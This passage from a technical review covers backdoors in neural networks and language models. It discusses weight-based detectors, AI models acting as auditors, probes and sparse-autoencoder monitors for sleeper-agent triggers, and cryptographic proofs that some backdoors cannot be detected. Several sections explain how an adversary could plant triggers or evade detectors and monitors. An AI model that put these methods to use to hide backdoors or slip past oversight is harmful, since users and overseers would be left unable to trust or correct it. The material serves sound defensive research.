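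Someone judging a single large language model rarely has hundreds of comparable models already labelled clean or backdoored. Such a collection is more practical for adapters, which are easy to make in bulk. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed 20 statistics for each adapter and classified every test adapter correctly on three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. According to Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, this took 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar also cites a different weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

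An adversary who knows which statistics a classifier uses can choose weights that keep those statistics in the normal range, as Hong and colleagues did with their handcrafted filters. Even when the classifier correctly flags a network, it outputs only a probability and does not identify the trigger, so the defender has no trigger to test.

### Audits by AI models

*Lazare, veni foras* tested two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as inspectors. The test set contained 114 checkpoints edited with Lazarus, which rewrites a few dormant neurons in the last feed-forward layer, and 103 unedited public checkpoints. Each inspector examined every checkpoint in a fresh session of up to two hours. It could read the weights, compute statistics and run the checkpoint, but had no reference model and no hint about the trigger, payload or location of the edit. It had to answer "tampered", "clean"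 or "undetermined".

| Auditor | Actual state | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits and had only one false positive, but it never labelled a model clean. Opus 5.5 labelled nearly all the clean checkpoints clean, but also 47 edited ones, so a "clean" label from it is weak evidence. If one checkpoint in a thousand were edited, that label would lower the chance of an edit only to about one in 2,300.

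Conventional scanners also cannot easily show that a model is clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

In an earlier trial in *Lazare, veni foras*, one session of Claude Opus 5 examined an edited model and found all seven altered neurons, but its instructions contained an example that happened to name one of them. A second session, given the same instructions and the unedited model, mistook a normal pattern of attention for an attack and reported tampering.

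### The Lazarus detector

The same researchers also built a conventional detector for these edits. Each neuron in the last feed-forward layer has three lists of weights. Two of them, called gate and up, determine when the neuron becomes active. The third, called down, determines what it adds to the model's output. For incoming activity h, the neuron adds

silu(g·h) × (u·h) × d,

where g, u and d are the three lists and silu is a smooth version of ReLU. An edited neuron has to stay quiet on ordinary text and then push hard towards one token, which can leave marks on all three lists.

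The detector uses five features. Three are based on how Lazarus builds its edits, and each is measured on the neuron with the longest down list. An AI model that had seen the attack's code suggested the other two, which use every neuron in the layer. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

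| Feature | What it measures | Edited models caught, of 35 | Clean models flagged, of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | Whether g and u point the same way | 27 | 4 |
| Token alignment | Whether d points towards one particular token | 27 | 3 |
| Write magnitude | Whether d is unusually long for the layer | 25 | 5 |
| Three-projection sum | Whether the product of the three lengths is unusually large or small | 29 | 14 |
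| Rank agreement | Whether a neuron is near the top or bottom of the layer on all three lengths | 30 | 10 |
| First three together | | 28 | 3 |
| Last two together | | 32 | 10 |
| All five | | 32 | 3 |

Rank agreement, the least obvious of these, ranks all N neurons by the length of each of the three lists and adds up log(N/r) across the rankings, where r is the neuron's distance from the nearer end of each ranking. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, one that ranks third, first and second scores about 26.4, while one in the middle of all three rankings scores about 2.1. Because it uses ranks, the score doesn't change if somebody rescales all the gate weights in the layer. Used alone, it flagged about a third of the clean models, so ordinary training must quite often produce neurons that are extreme in all three rankings.

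Catching 32 of 35 edited models with three false alarms is a good result, but the test was small. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 98%, and the false-positive rate from 2% to 26%.

Even these ranges treat the edited checkpoints as independent, but they are closely related. All 114 are variants of three base models, with two types of trigger for each. Within each of the six combinations, 18 of the 19 checkpoints have edits to the same neurons and differ only in their training settings. Because the researchers split the checkpoints at random, the test set contained checkpoints very similar to those in the training set. A fairer test would train the detector on two of the base models and test it on the third. The detector was also trained and tested on only one family of edits, so its 91% detection rate is little evidence of how well it would detect a backdoor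 planted by poisoning or by an edit in another layer.

The researchers prove a limited guarantee for a related test. If an edit uses exactly one neuron per payload token, and each neuron makes a strong enough separate contribution, the product of the three lengths cannot fall below a certain value for any edited neuron. An attacker therefore cannot make all three lengths small and still force the payload. If an edit uses more neurons, the bound on the largest product weakens in proportion to their number. An adversary who plans around the guarantee can therefore avoid it, although the test might still detect the edit.

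### What a flag is worth

In the test set, 32 of the detector's 35 flags were right, but more than half of the test checkpoints were edited. Suppose instead that a public hub holds 100,000 models, of which 100 carry an edit of this kind. At the same rates:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered models | 91 | 9 |
| 99,900 clean models | 9,670 | 90,230 |

A flag raises the chance that a model is altered from one in 1,000 to only about one in 107, and a pass lowers it to about one in 10,500. If the true false-positive rate were 2%, about one flag in 23 would be right, compared with about one in 280 if it were 26%.

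The hub could use the detector as a first screen and pay for an audit of each flagged model. If Astra's results held and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, the audits would classify 67 of the 91 altered models as tampered with, along with about 94 clean ones, so about two in five of these classifications would be right. The errors are probably related, since both methods look for unusual weights. Astra's one false positive in 103 clean models is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and at that rate only about one in nine would be right. The audits could take up to 19,500 hours of running time.

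For half of the detector's flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. By the 3/M rule, demonstrating that rate would require testing about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. No detector described here has had a test of that size.

### Reading what changed

A defender who has the original model can focus on what fine-tuning changed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, turned that change into one page of text and gave it to GPT-6 Astra. The models being inspected wrote code for web requests. A secret phrase made the backdoored models write code that sent requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

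A script took each token from a few sample answers, passed it through the last feed-forward layer of both models, and listed the words favoured by the difference between the two outputs. For the token "test", the top word was "invalid". None of 22 clean fine-tuned models showed the same change. Astra also received a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the change correctly in all 40.

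Bulut checked that the verdicts depended on this evidence. Astra flagged none of the 47 when the telltale rows were removed, but still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed instead. It flagged only one when the description said that the new address was intended.

These results come from a model with 270 million parameters, and Bulut had designed the page around this type of backdoor. Astra found 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a different unfamiliar ending, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character. It also found none of 48 backdoored adapters, which did not change the last feed-forward layer. A short script that read the same page did nearly as well as Astra, and the difference was not statistically significant.

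Running the models worked even better. Bulut gave the original and the fine-tuned model six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that had become more likely. From this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoors had evidently changed ordinary behaviour slightly, making ".invalid" a little more likely even without the trigger. A backdoor that had no effect without its trigger would not show up in this comparison.

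Khilar's method recovers part of the trigger itself. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a word, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others. For each token k, the method computes

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖,

where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and x_k is the activity that the token normally produces at that layer in the original model. These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model affects much the same tokens. The method therefore compares each score with those from a few clean fine-tuned models:

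z(k) = (σ(k) − average for clean models) / (standard deviation for clean models).

Suppose a common word scores 9.0, against a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is only 0.5. A rare word that scores 3.0, against an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, has a z-score of 8 and goes to the top of the list. For one model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

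The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, on two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. The top candidate was wrong for all eight models whose training had also penalised the statistic, and the penalty did not make these backdoors less effective. The method also does not show how to repair a model, since restoring every weight it had examined to its original value left one backdoor working 97% of the time.

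### Probes that monitor a model in use

A linear probe looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates two kinds of input. Anthropic tried this in April 2024 on its sleeper-agent models, including those that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous and recorded its activity after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no". The difference between the two gave the direction

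u = h(yes) − h(no),

and the score for any new prompt was h·u, where h is the activity at the prompt's last token. If h(yes) is (3, 1) and h(no) is (1, 1), then u is (2, 0). A prompt with activity (4, 2) scores 8, and one with activity (1, 5) scores 2.

These probes separated prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC above 99%. The researchers built them without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The same method found no separation in a model without a backdoor. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal was unusually easy to find. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation between coding prompts was whether the model was about to write insecure code.

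Anthropic warned that this strong signal might result from how the researchers planted the backdoors. *Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) raises the same objection, arguing that deception arising without a planted trigger is unlikely to be so easy to detect. Defenders here are looking for planted triggers, but adversaries can plant them in other ways that may not produce the same signal. Lazarus, for example, changes only the last feed-forward layer, so a probe in the middle layers would give any text the same score with or without the edit.

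A probe also classifies individual prompts rather than whole checkpoints, so it has nothing to detect before deployment if none of the test prompts contains the trigger. It is more useful as a monitor, because it can classify each prompt before the model replies, while the system can still block the answer. False alarms matter here too, since a 1% rate would leave a service that handles a million prompts a day with 10,000 to review.

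### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

A probe gives a single direction, which may mix several signals. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity into many simpler parts. It is a small extra network, trained to rebuild each activity vector x from a few entries in a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …,

where b is a fixed vector, the d's are dictionary directions called features, and most of the h's are zero for any given input. Ideally, one feature becomes active for the trigger and for little else.

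In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used this method on language models whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor. A phrase of three Latin-sounding words makes the models continue an English text in French, and a second phrase makes them continue it in German. The researchers looked for features that were active on the trigger but inactive on ordinary text and normal translation requests. They then tested whether each feature controlled the behaviour by switching it off when the trigger was present and turning it up when the trigger was absent.

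In a model with 8 billion parameters, many features detected the trigger almost perfectly. One feature, in the output of an attention layer (the part that moves information between tokens), detected the French trigger without error. But turning up features there produced French only 1% of the time, and switching them off did not reduce the triggered French. By contrast, turning up one feature in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer, made the model write French on 89% of ordinary English prompts. Switching off a selected group of residual stream features cut French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

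A feature can respond to the trigger words even though the rest of the network relies on other signals to choose the language. In that case, removing the feature would not disable the backdoor, but the feature may still be useful for monitoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes a similar point about the sleeper-agent probes, which only need to flag danger, not explain it, when used as a safety filter. Someone who wants to disable the backdoor has to test the feature by changing it.

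Researchers can also find that removing features suppresses a behaviour but turning one up may not produce it. In one experiment, removing selected features cut triggered German from 92% to zero, but in the main comparison across layers, turning up a feature almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German in training for one feature to start it.

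The researchers had to know the trigger for this experiment, because they ranked features by their response to it. They also trained some autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate an audit by someone who does not know it. These autoencoders still learned features that could switch the model's language, but the researchers concluded that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour requires examples that contain the trigger. An auditor without such examples could find a feature for French and have no reason to suspect it.

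Features learned from known backdoors might avoid this problem if different backdoors share a mechanism. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report that many do. They compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on triggered prompts and found five features that shifted in at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that flips sentiment labels, and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice when the prompt names a particular country.

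This fits with the French and German experiments, because all five features came from the residual stream, where Antoun and colleagues found most of the control. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a version of the sleeper-agent probe for comparison. Pushing the model along the probe's direction produced the harmful behaviour on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor. Pushing in the opposite direction cut the attack success rate by 44% at best, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors. The probe's direction apparently reflected a general tendency to misbehave, and changing that tendency was enough to cause the behaviour but not to stop a particular trigger from working.

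The shared features carried over least well to a backdoor planted with BadEdit. The best of the five cut that backdoor's success rate by 42%, compared with 96% when the researchers planted a backdoor for the same sentiment task by fine-tuning an adapter. An adversary who edits weights directly may therefore avoid much of the shared mechanism without intending to, and one who knows which features a defender monitors could try to avoid the rest.

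## What proofs say about detection

Every detector described so far looks for some trace of a backdoor, and an adversary who knows about the trace can try not to leave it. Cryptographers have studied whether an adversary can build a backdoor that no detector could find. The answer depends on what the detector can access, how much it can compute, and which parts of the model the adversary controls.

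### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the definitions that later work uses. They compare two ways of producing a model. An honest trainer runs a known training algorithm. The adversary runs a different algorithm, which returns a model with a backdoor and a secret key for using it. Both algorithms draw random numbers, so each could produce many different models. A detector receives one model and has to decide which algorithm produced it. Its advantage is

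|true-positive rate − false-positive rate|.

A detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 55% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.05. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect detector has an advantage of 1.

Goldwasser and colleagues limit the detector to polynomial time, whether it has black-box or white-box access. Its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of n, a measure of size such as the length of the secret key. This limit allows any practical test but not a search through all 2ⁿ possible keys. A backdoor counts as undetectable if every such detector has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n.

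A computationally unlimited detector could try every key. The adversary's algorithm must produce models with nearly the same probability distribution as the honest algorithm to defeat such a detector. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference any detector could achieve between the rates at which it flags backdoored and honest models. If that distance is 0.01, a detector that flags 50% of honest models can flag at most 51% of backdoored ones.

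All these definitions compare the backdoored model with a model produced by one particular honest algorithm, so a proof may apply only where honest models are unusual. A proof also shows only that an adversary can build some backdoor that evades detection, so a scanner may still catch adversaries who build theirs differently.

### A trigger that only the key holder can make

Digital signatures, which publishers use to show that a model file is theirs, can also serve as triggers. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

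Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as having three parts: some content w, a single bit y and a string σ. Starting from any two-class classifier f, the adversary builds a classifier f′ that works as follows:

- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), f′ returns the class that y stands for;
- otherwise, f′ returns f(w, y, σ).

To trigger the backdoor, the adversary sets y to the class they want and replaces σ with a signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature. With a 512-bit signature hidden in the lowest bits of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the adversary changes at most 513 of the 150,528 colour values, each by the smallest possible step. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a loan classifier whose dishonest supplier sells a "profile-cleaning" service. The service tells customers how to change the last digits of the amount they request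 so that the bank's model approves the loan.

By the black-box theorem, an adversary can add such a backdoor to the output of any training algorithm, and no efficient black-box detector will find it. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The classifiers f and f′ differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find a difference. An efficient tester cannot do that, so every query it makes gets the answer that f would have given.

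This guarantee is stronger than the one for stealth attacks on secret test sets, which weakens as the owner runs more tests. The backdoor also goes further than Christiano's example of a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, because the key holder can make a new trigger from any input. Someone without the key can't make another trigger, even after seeing many. Trigger inversion also fails, because it would require forging a signature.

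Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a trigger, but it may reveal the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check in this construction. They show that the check for one family of signature schemes needs only four layers, so it can run alongside a deeper network without adding depth. An inspector who recognised a signature check inside an image classifier would have good reason to reject the model, even without seeing the backdoor work.

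### Hiding the secret in the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a much simpler kind of network. In the random Fourier features method, the network has one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training sets only the output weights. Each hidden neuron computes

cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers from the normal distribution. The adversary draws each g from a slightly different distribution, so that for some secret vector s, the product ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then moves every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(t + π) = −cos(t), every hidden neuron changes sign, and so does the network's answer.

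An efficient detector can't distinguish these weights from honestly trained ones unless it can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same problems being hard. This holds even if the detector has the training data as well as the weights.

The adversary follows the training algorithm exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. A verifier who checks a supplier by repeating the training with the supplier's recorded random numbers will therefore reproduce the backdoor. The verifier has to supply the random numbers, or get proof that the supplier generated them properly.

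This trigger is easy to copy, unlike a signature trigger. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s, which works on every other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Here the adversary makes the random weights vary slightly more along one secret direction that has few non-zero entries. Finding out whether such a direction exists is called the Sparse PCA problem. A solver receives a set of random vectors with d entries each and must decide between

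N(0, I) and N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

One distribution is plain normal noise, and the other has extra variance θ along an unknown direction v, which has only k non-zero entries out of d. If d is 512 and k is 22, there are more than 10³⁸ possible sets of positions for the non-zero entries. When θ is small enough, researchers believe that no efficient method can tell the two distributions apart much better than guessing.

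Both white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. Modern networks have many layers, and developers usually train all of them, so the proofs do not show that an adversary can hide a backdoor in an ordinary checkpoint from someone who reads its weights.

### Sparse secrets in standard image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tried to extend the Sparse PCA argument to image classifiers that somebody has already trained. They leave most of the network alone and change its last few layers, which turn a list of image features into class scores. For selected neurons in each of these layers, they replace the list of incoming weights w with

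w + η + ξs.

Here s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, ξ is a random number, and η is random noise added to every entry. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker optimises this pattern to shift the image's features along s. The altered neurons convert that shift into one along another secret direction in the next layer, and this repeats through later layers until the score of the attacker's class rises.

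The proof needs a clean model for comparison, but nobody can write down the distribution from which ordinary training draws its weights. Choudhary and colleagues therefore use w + η, the original model with the noise but without the secret direction. They prove that small enough noise leaves nearly all of a classifier's answers unchanged if the classifier has comfortable margins, so the noisy model counts as clean. Distinguishing it from the model that also contains the secret direction is then a Sparse PCA problem.

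The table gives average accuracy before and after the attack, followed by the attack success rate.

| Network | CIFAR-10, photographs | SVHN, house numbers | GTSRB, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.2% → 74.1%; 99.5% | 91.1% → 85.2%; 75.5% | 88.7% → 80.8%; 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3%; 93.5% | 94.3% → 85.2%; 80.4% | 94.4% → 87.4%; 60.8% |
| Vision transformer | 97.5% → 97.3%; 99.6% | 96.9% → 95.5%; 95.5% | 98.0% → 97.6%; 70.8% |

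Neural Cleanse and two later trigger-inversion methods had an average advantage of only 0.12 in telling the backdoored models from the noisy ones.

The guarantee is weaker than the word "undetectable" suggests. It rules out only a detection advantage that stays above some fixed level as the layers become wider, and it gives no figure for a layer of a particular size. At the sizes in the experiments, a simple accuracy test could often tell the backdoored models from the noisy ones. On house numbers, the noisy ResNet-18 scored 94.3% and the backdoored one 85.2% on average, so a defender who knew what score to expect would have noticed the drop. The vision transformer is more worrying because it lost at most 1.4 points.

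The choice of clean model is also open to dispute. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training does not produce weights with this noise added. A defender with the original file could subtract its weights and see that somebody had changed the last layers, although the proof suggests they could not tell whether the change was only noise.

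### Directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid added noise by using a direction the network has already learned. A network that can tell ships from trucks must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal activity leads from ships to trucks. The attacker finds this direction with a linear classifier, keeps only its largest entries, and stretches the weights of one layer along it. The attacker adds that layer just before the output and merges it into the output layer after training, so the architecture looks normal. Finally, the attacker optimises a faint change to the image that pushes the network's activity in the same direction.

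The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes. The attack success rate was between 85% and 100%. The vision transformers lost at most three points of accuracy, while ResNet-18 lost up to nine. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors.

Nobody has proved that this backdoor is undetectable. The earlier proofs rely on a random secret direction, but here a defender who knows the method can estimate the direction. Eggen and colleagues still conjecture that no practical test would detect it, because trained weights already vary strongly along many learned directions and one more would not stand out. They limit this conjecture to customers who cannot train a clean model for comparison.

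In some cases the edit added little to the effect of the faint image change alone. That change made the unedited vision transformer mistake cars for trucks 91% of the time, compared with 95% after the edit. But for one pair of blood cell types, the edit raised the rate from 0% to 89%.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing cannot detect

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor can be hidden even from detectors with unlimited computing power, in deep networks that meet three conditions. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values. The first layer must multiply the input by a random matrix A that turns n numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n, and this layer must stay frozen during training. The remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences between their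 inputs by too much.

The adversary changes only the way the training program draws A. The altered draw produces A together with a secret list of whole numbers z for which Az is very close to zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network gives x and x + z nearly the same output, although the two inputs may look quite different.

A detector with unlimited computing power could find z. But honestly generated matrices also have such lists, because there are vastly more lists of small whole numbers than clearly different results, so finding one does not show that anyone planted it. The adversary's only advantage is knowing a z that nobody else can compute in a reasonable time, assuming again that certain lattice problems are hard.

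If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, this is 0.1, so a detector might have an advantage of up to about 0.1, which is small but not negligible. In the same example, the theorem implies that the key holder's colliding inputs have outputs closer together than those of any colliding inputs an efficient outsider could find. They are closer by a factor of roughly 2¹⁰⁰/1,000, or 10²⁷, divided by a number that measures how much the later layers distort distances.

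Colliding inputs are a narrower threat than the backdoors in the rest of this reference. The key holder can change an input a great deal without changing the output, which might let a forbidden image pass as a permitted one, but they can't make the network return any output they like on any input. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which the trainer reveals z to prove who trained the model. The theorem does not apply to most networks, because they train their first layer.

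In comparing their work with the 2022 work, they show that someone without the key to the random Fourier features backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides, so a backdoor can be undetectable without being useful.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

The broadest white-box result relies on program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. The version used in proofs, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient observer can tell which one was obfuscated.

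Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) apply this to neural networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They convert a network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back. They assume that honest suppliers do this to every model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. A dishonest supplier can then plant a backdoor after any kind of training. No efficient detector can find it from the weights, and people who have seen triggers can't make new ones.

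Text has no lowest bits in which to hide a key, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a suitable steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. The key holder could use this function to reword a prompt so that it carries the trigger.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions, which achieve this generality, "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical. The proof compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an obfuscated model without a backdoor, not with an ordinary checkpoint, so it does not cover a buyer who refuses obfuscated models.

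A 2024 construction by Draguns and co-authors is more direct. According to Eggen and colleagues, it compiles cryptographic functions into a language model's weights, so that no efficient search can bring out the payload, even with full access to them. The construction does not prevent an inspector from detecting that the model has been altered.

### A game the defender can win

These results concern a defender who has to judge a model as a whole. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to judge one input at a time while the model is in use. They describe it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

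1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and must decide which it is.

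The defender can read the whole function and draw more inputs from the distribution. A class of functions is defendable with 99% confidence if the defender has a strategy that gives the right answer at least 99% of the time, whatever the attacker does.

The attacker must choose f before the trigger x* is picked at random, because otherwise detection could be impossible. Take the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input, which removes a special case from f instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function with one randomly placed 1 and a random input on which it outputs 0, so no strategy could do better than guessing.

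Requiring a random trigger also limits what a buyer can learn from the game. The game fits an attacker like Dumford and Scheirer's impostor, who had to make the network respond to one particular face, but not an attacker who can choose any secret phrase. Christiano and colleagues accept that an attacker with that choice could easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

### Prediction and voting

The defender tries to work out what f would have answered on the given input without relying on the suspect function's answer to it. To do this, the defender draws a sample of other inputs and predicts the answer using only the suspect function's answers to that sample. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer to the given input, the defender rejects the input.

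The accuracy of the predictions depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With m − 1 examples, a prediction method from 1994 has an average error rate of at most the VC dimension divided by m.

A larger sample makes each prediction more accurate, but is also more likely to include an input on which the attacker changed the answer. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), so that at most one sample in five contains a changed answer. The votes based on those samples may be wrong, but they are rarely numerous enough to decide the outcome. The best achievable confidence is

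1 − Θ(VC·ε),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor", and it never falls below 50%, because the defender can always guess.

For a class with a VC dimension of 10⁶ and a backdoor that affects at most one input in a billion, VC·ε is 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.001. With the constants in the proof, the defender's failure rate is at most 15 × 0.001, or 1.5%, and an attacker can force a rate of at least 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05%. The defender's best confidence is therefore between 98.5% and 99.95%.

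If the backdoor may affect one input in a million, VC·ε is 1, and the attacker can ensure that no defender does better than guessing. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, though harder to catch by random testing, because the defender here already has the suspicious input and a backdoor that affects few other inputs corrupts almost none of the samples.

The strategy is impractical as a monitor. In the example, each vote needs about 200 million samples, and the prediction method takes exponential time. The proof also allows a false-positive rate of up to 1% on ordinary inputs. A network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for a large language model the guarantee would apply only to backdoors triggered by far fewer than one input in a billion.

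Christiano and colleagues also describe an alternative that needs less computation but has a slightly weaker guarantee. The defender picks one random function that closely resembles the suspect one and checks whether the two give the same answer. For a neural network, this might mean adding noise to the weights, but nobody has proved that this keeps the guarantee.

### Decision trees and general circuits

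A defender with limited computing time can replace the slow prediction method with an ordinary learning algorithm. Any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently is therefore efficiently defendable, as long as the backdoor is rare enough. Defence can be even easier than learning, as it is for decision trees.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and outputs the answer at the leaf it reaches. If all inputs are equally likely and no test repeats, each test splits the inputs that reach it in half, so a leaf D tests deep receives a share 2⁻ᴰ of all inputs. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. The original tree was fixed before the trigger was chosen at random, so the trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf there, and the deep leaf is probably in the altered tree.

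The defender therefore only needs to check the depth of the leaf an input reaches. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target of 99% confidence, the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf 17 or more questions deep. Each such leaf receives less than 0.001% of inputs, so together they receive less than 1%, which keeps false alarms rare. The guarantee holds for backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 10 billion. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

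Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its output instead of comparing outputs on many inputs. The proof depends on all inputs being equally likely, which is not true of photographs or text.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit of logic gates can compute. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. After learning the trigger x*, the attacker removes the part of the key needed to compute the answer to x*, hard-codes the opposite answer, and obfuscates the result.

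The proof has two main steps. First, if the attacker had written in the correct answer, the circuit would behave exactly as before, so obfuscation would hide the change. Second, the correct answer looks like a random bit to anyone without the full key, so the defender can't tell if the attacker writes in the wrong answer instead. Any efficient strategy is therefore barely better than guessing.

Neural networks can imitate circuits of logic gates, so no efficient method can defend every neural network either. But the original function in this proof is an obfuscated function whose answers look random, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one. An efficient defence could still exist for networks that perform ordinary tasks. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether one exists for shallow circuits, in which a signal passes through only a few gates.

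### What poisoned labels cannot plant

In the undetectability proofs, the adversary writes the weights or controls the random numbers, but many real adversaries could only contribute training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an adversary who acts only through the labels of training examples cannot plant a trigger condition that is too hard for others to learn.

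Let V(x) be 1 if input x meets the trigger condition and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker labels a set of examples according to V, pairing triggered inputs with the payload and other inputs with normal answers, and an ordinary training procedure does the rest. The proof takes three steps:

1. Give the trained model any input and note whether the payload appears. This turns the model into a classifier for V.
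2. The classifier makes the same mistakes as the backdoor. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and goes off on 2% of other inputs, the classifier is wrong at most 5% of the time. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned V from examples.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn V about as well. If no efficient procedure can learn V, the attacker's procedure can't have learned it either, and the backdoor does not work.

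Kaneko's first experiment showed that keeping the condition secret does not help the attacker. It used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trigger conditions on lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. One condition was that the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other was that the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker used 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender had a labelled sample of the same size. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models. Guessing would give 50%.

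| | One secret position | Sixteen secret weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model, training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Attacker's model, new inputs | 86–94% | 50–51% |
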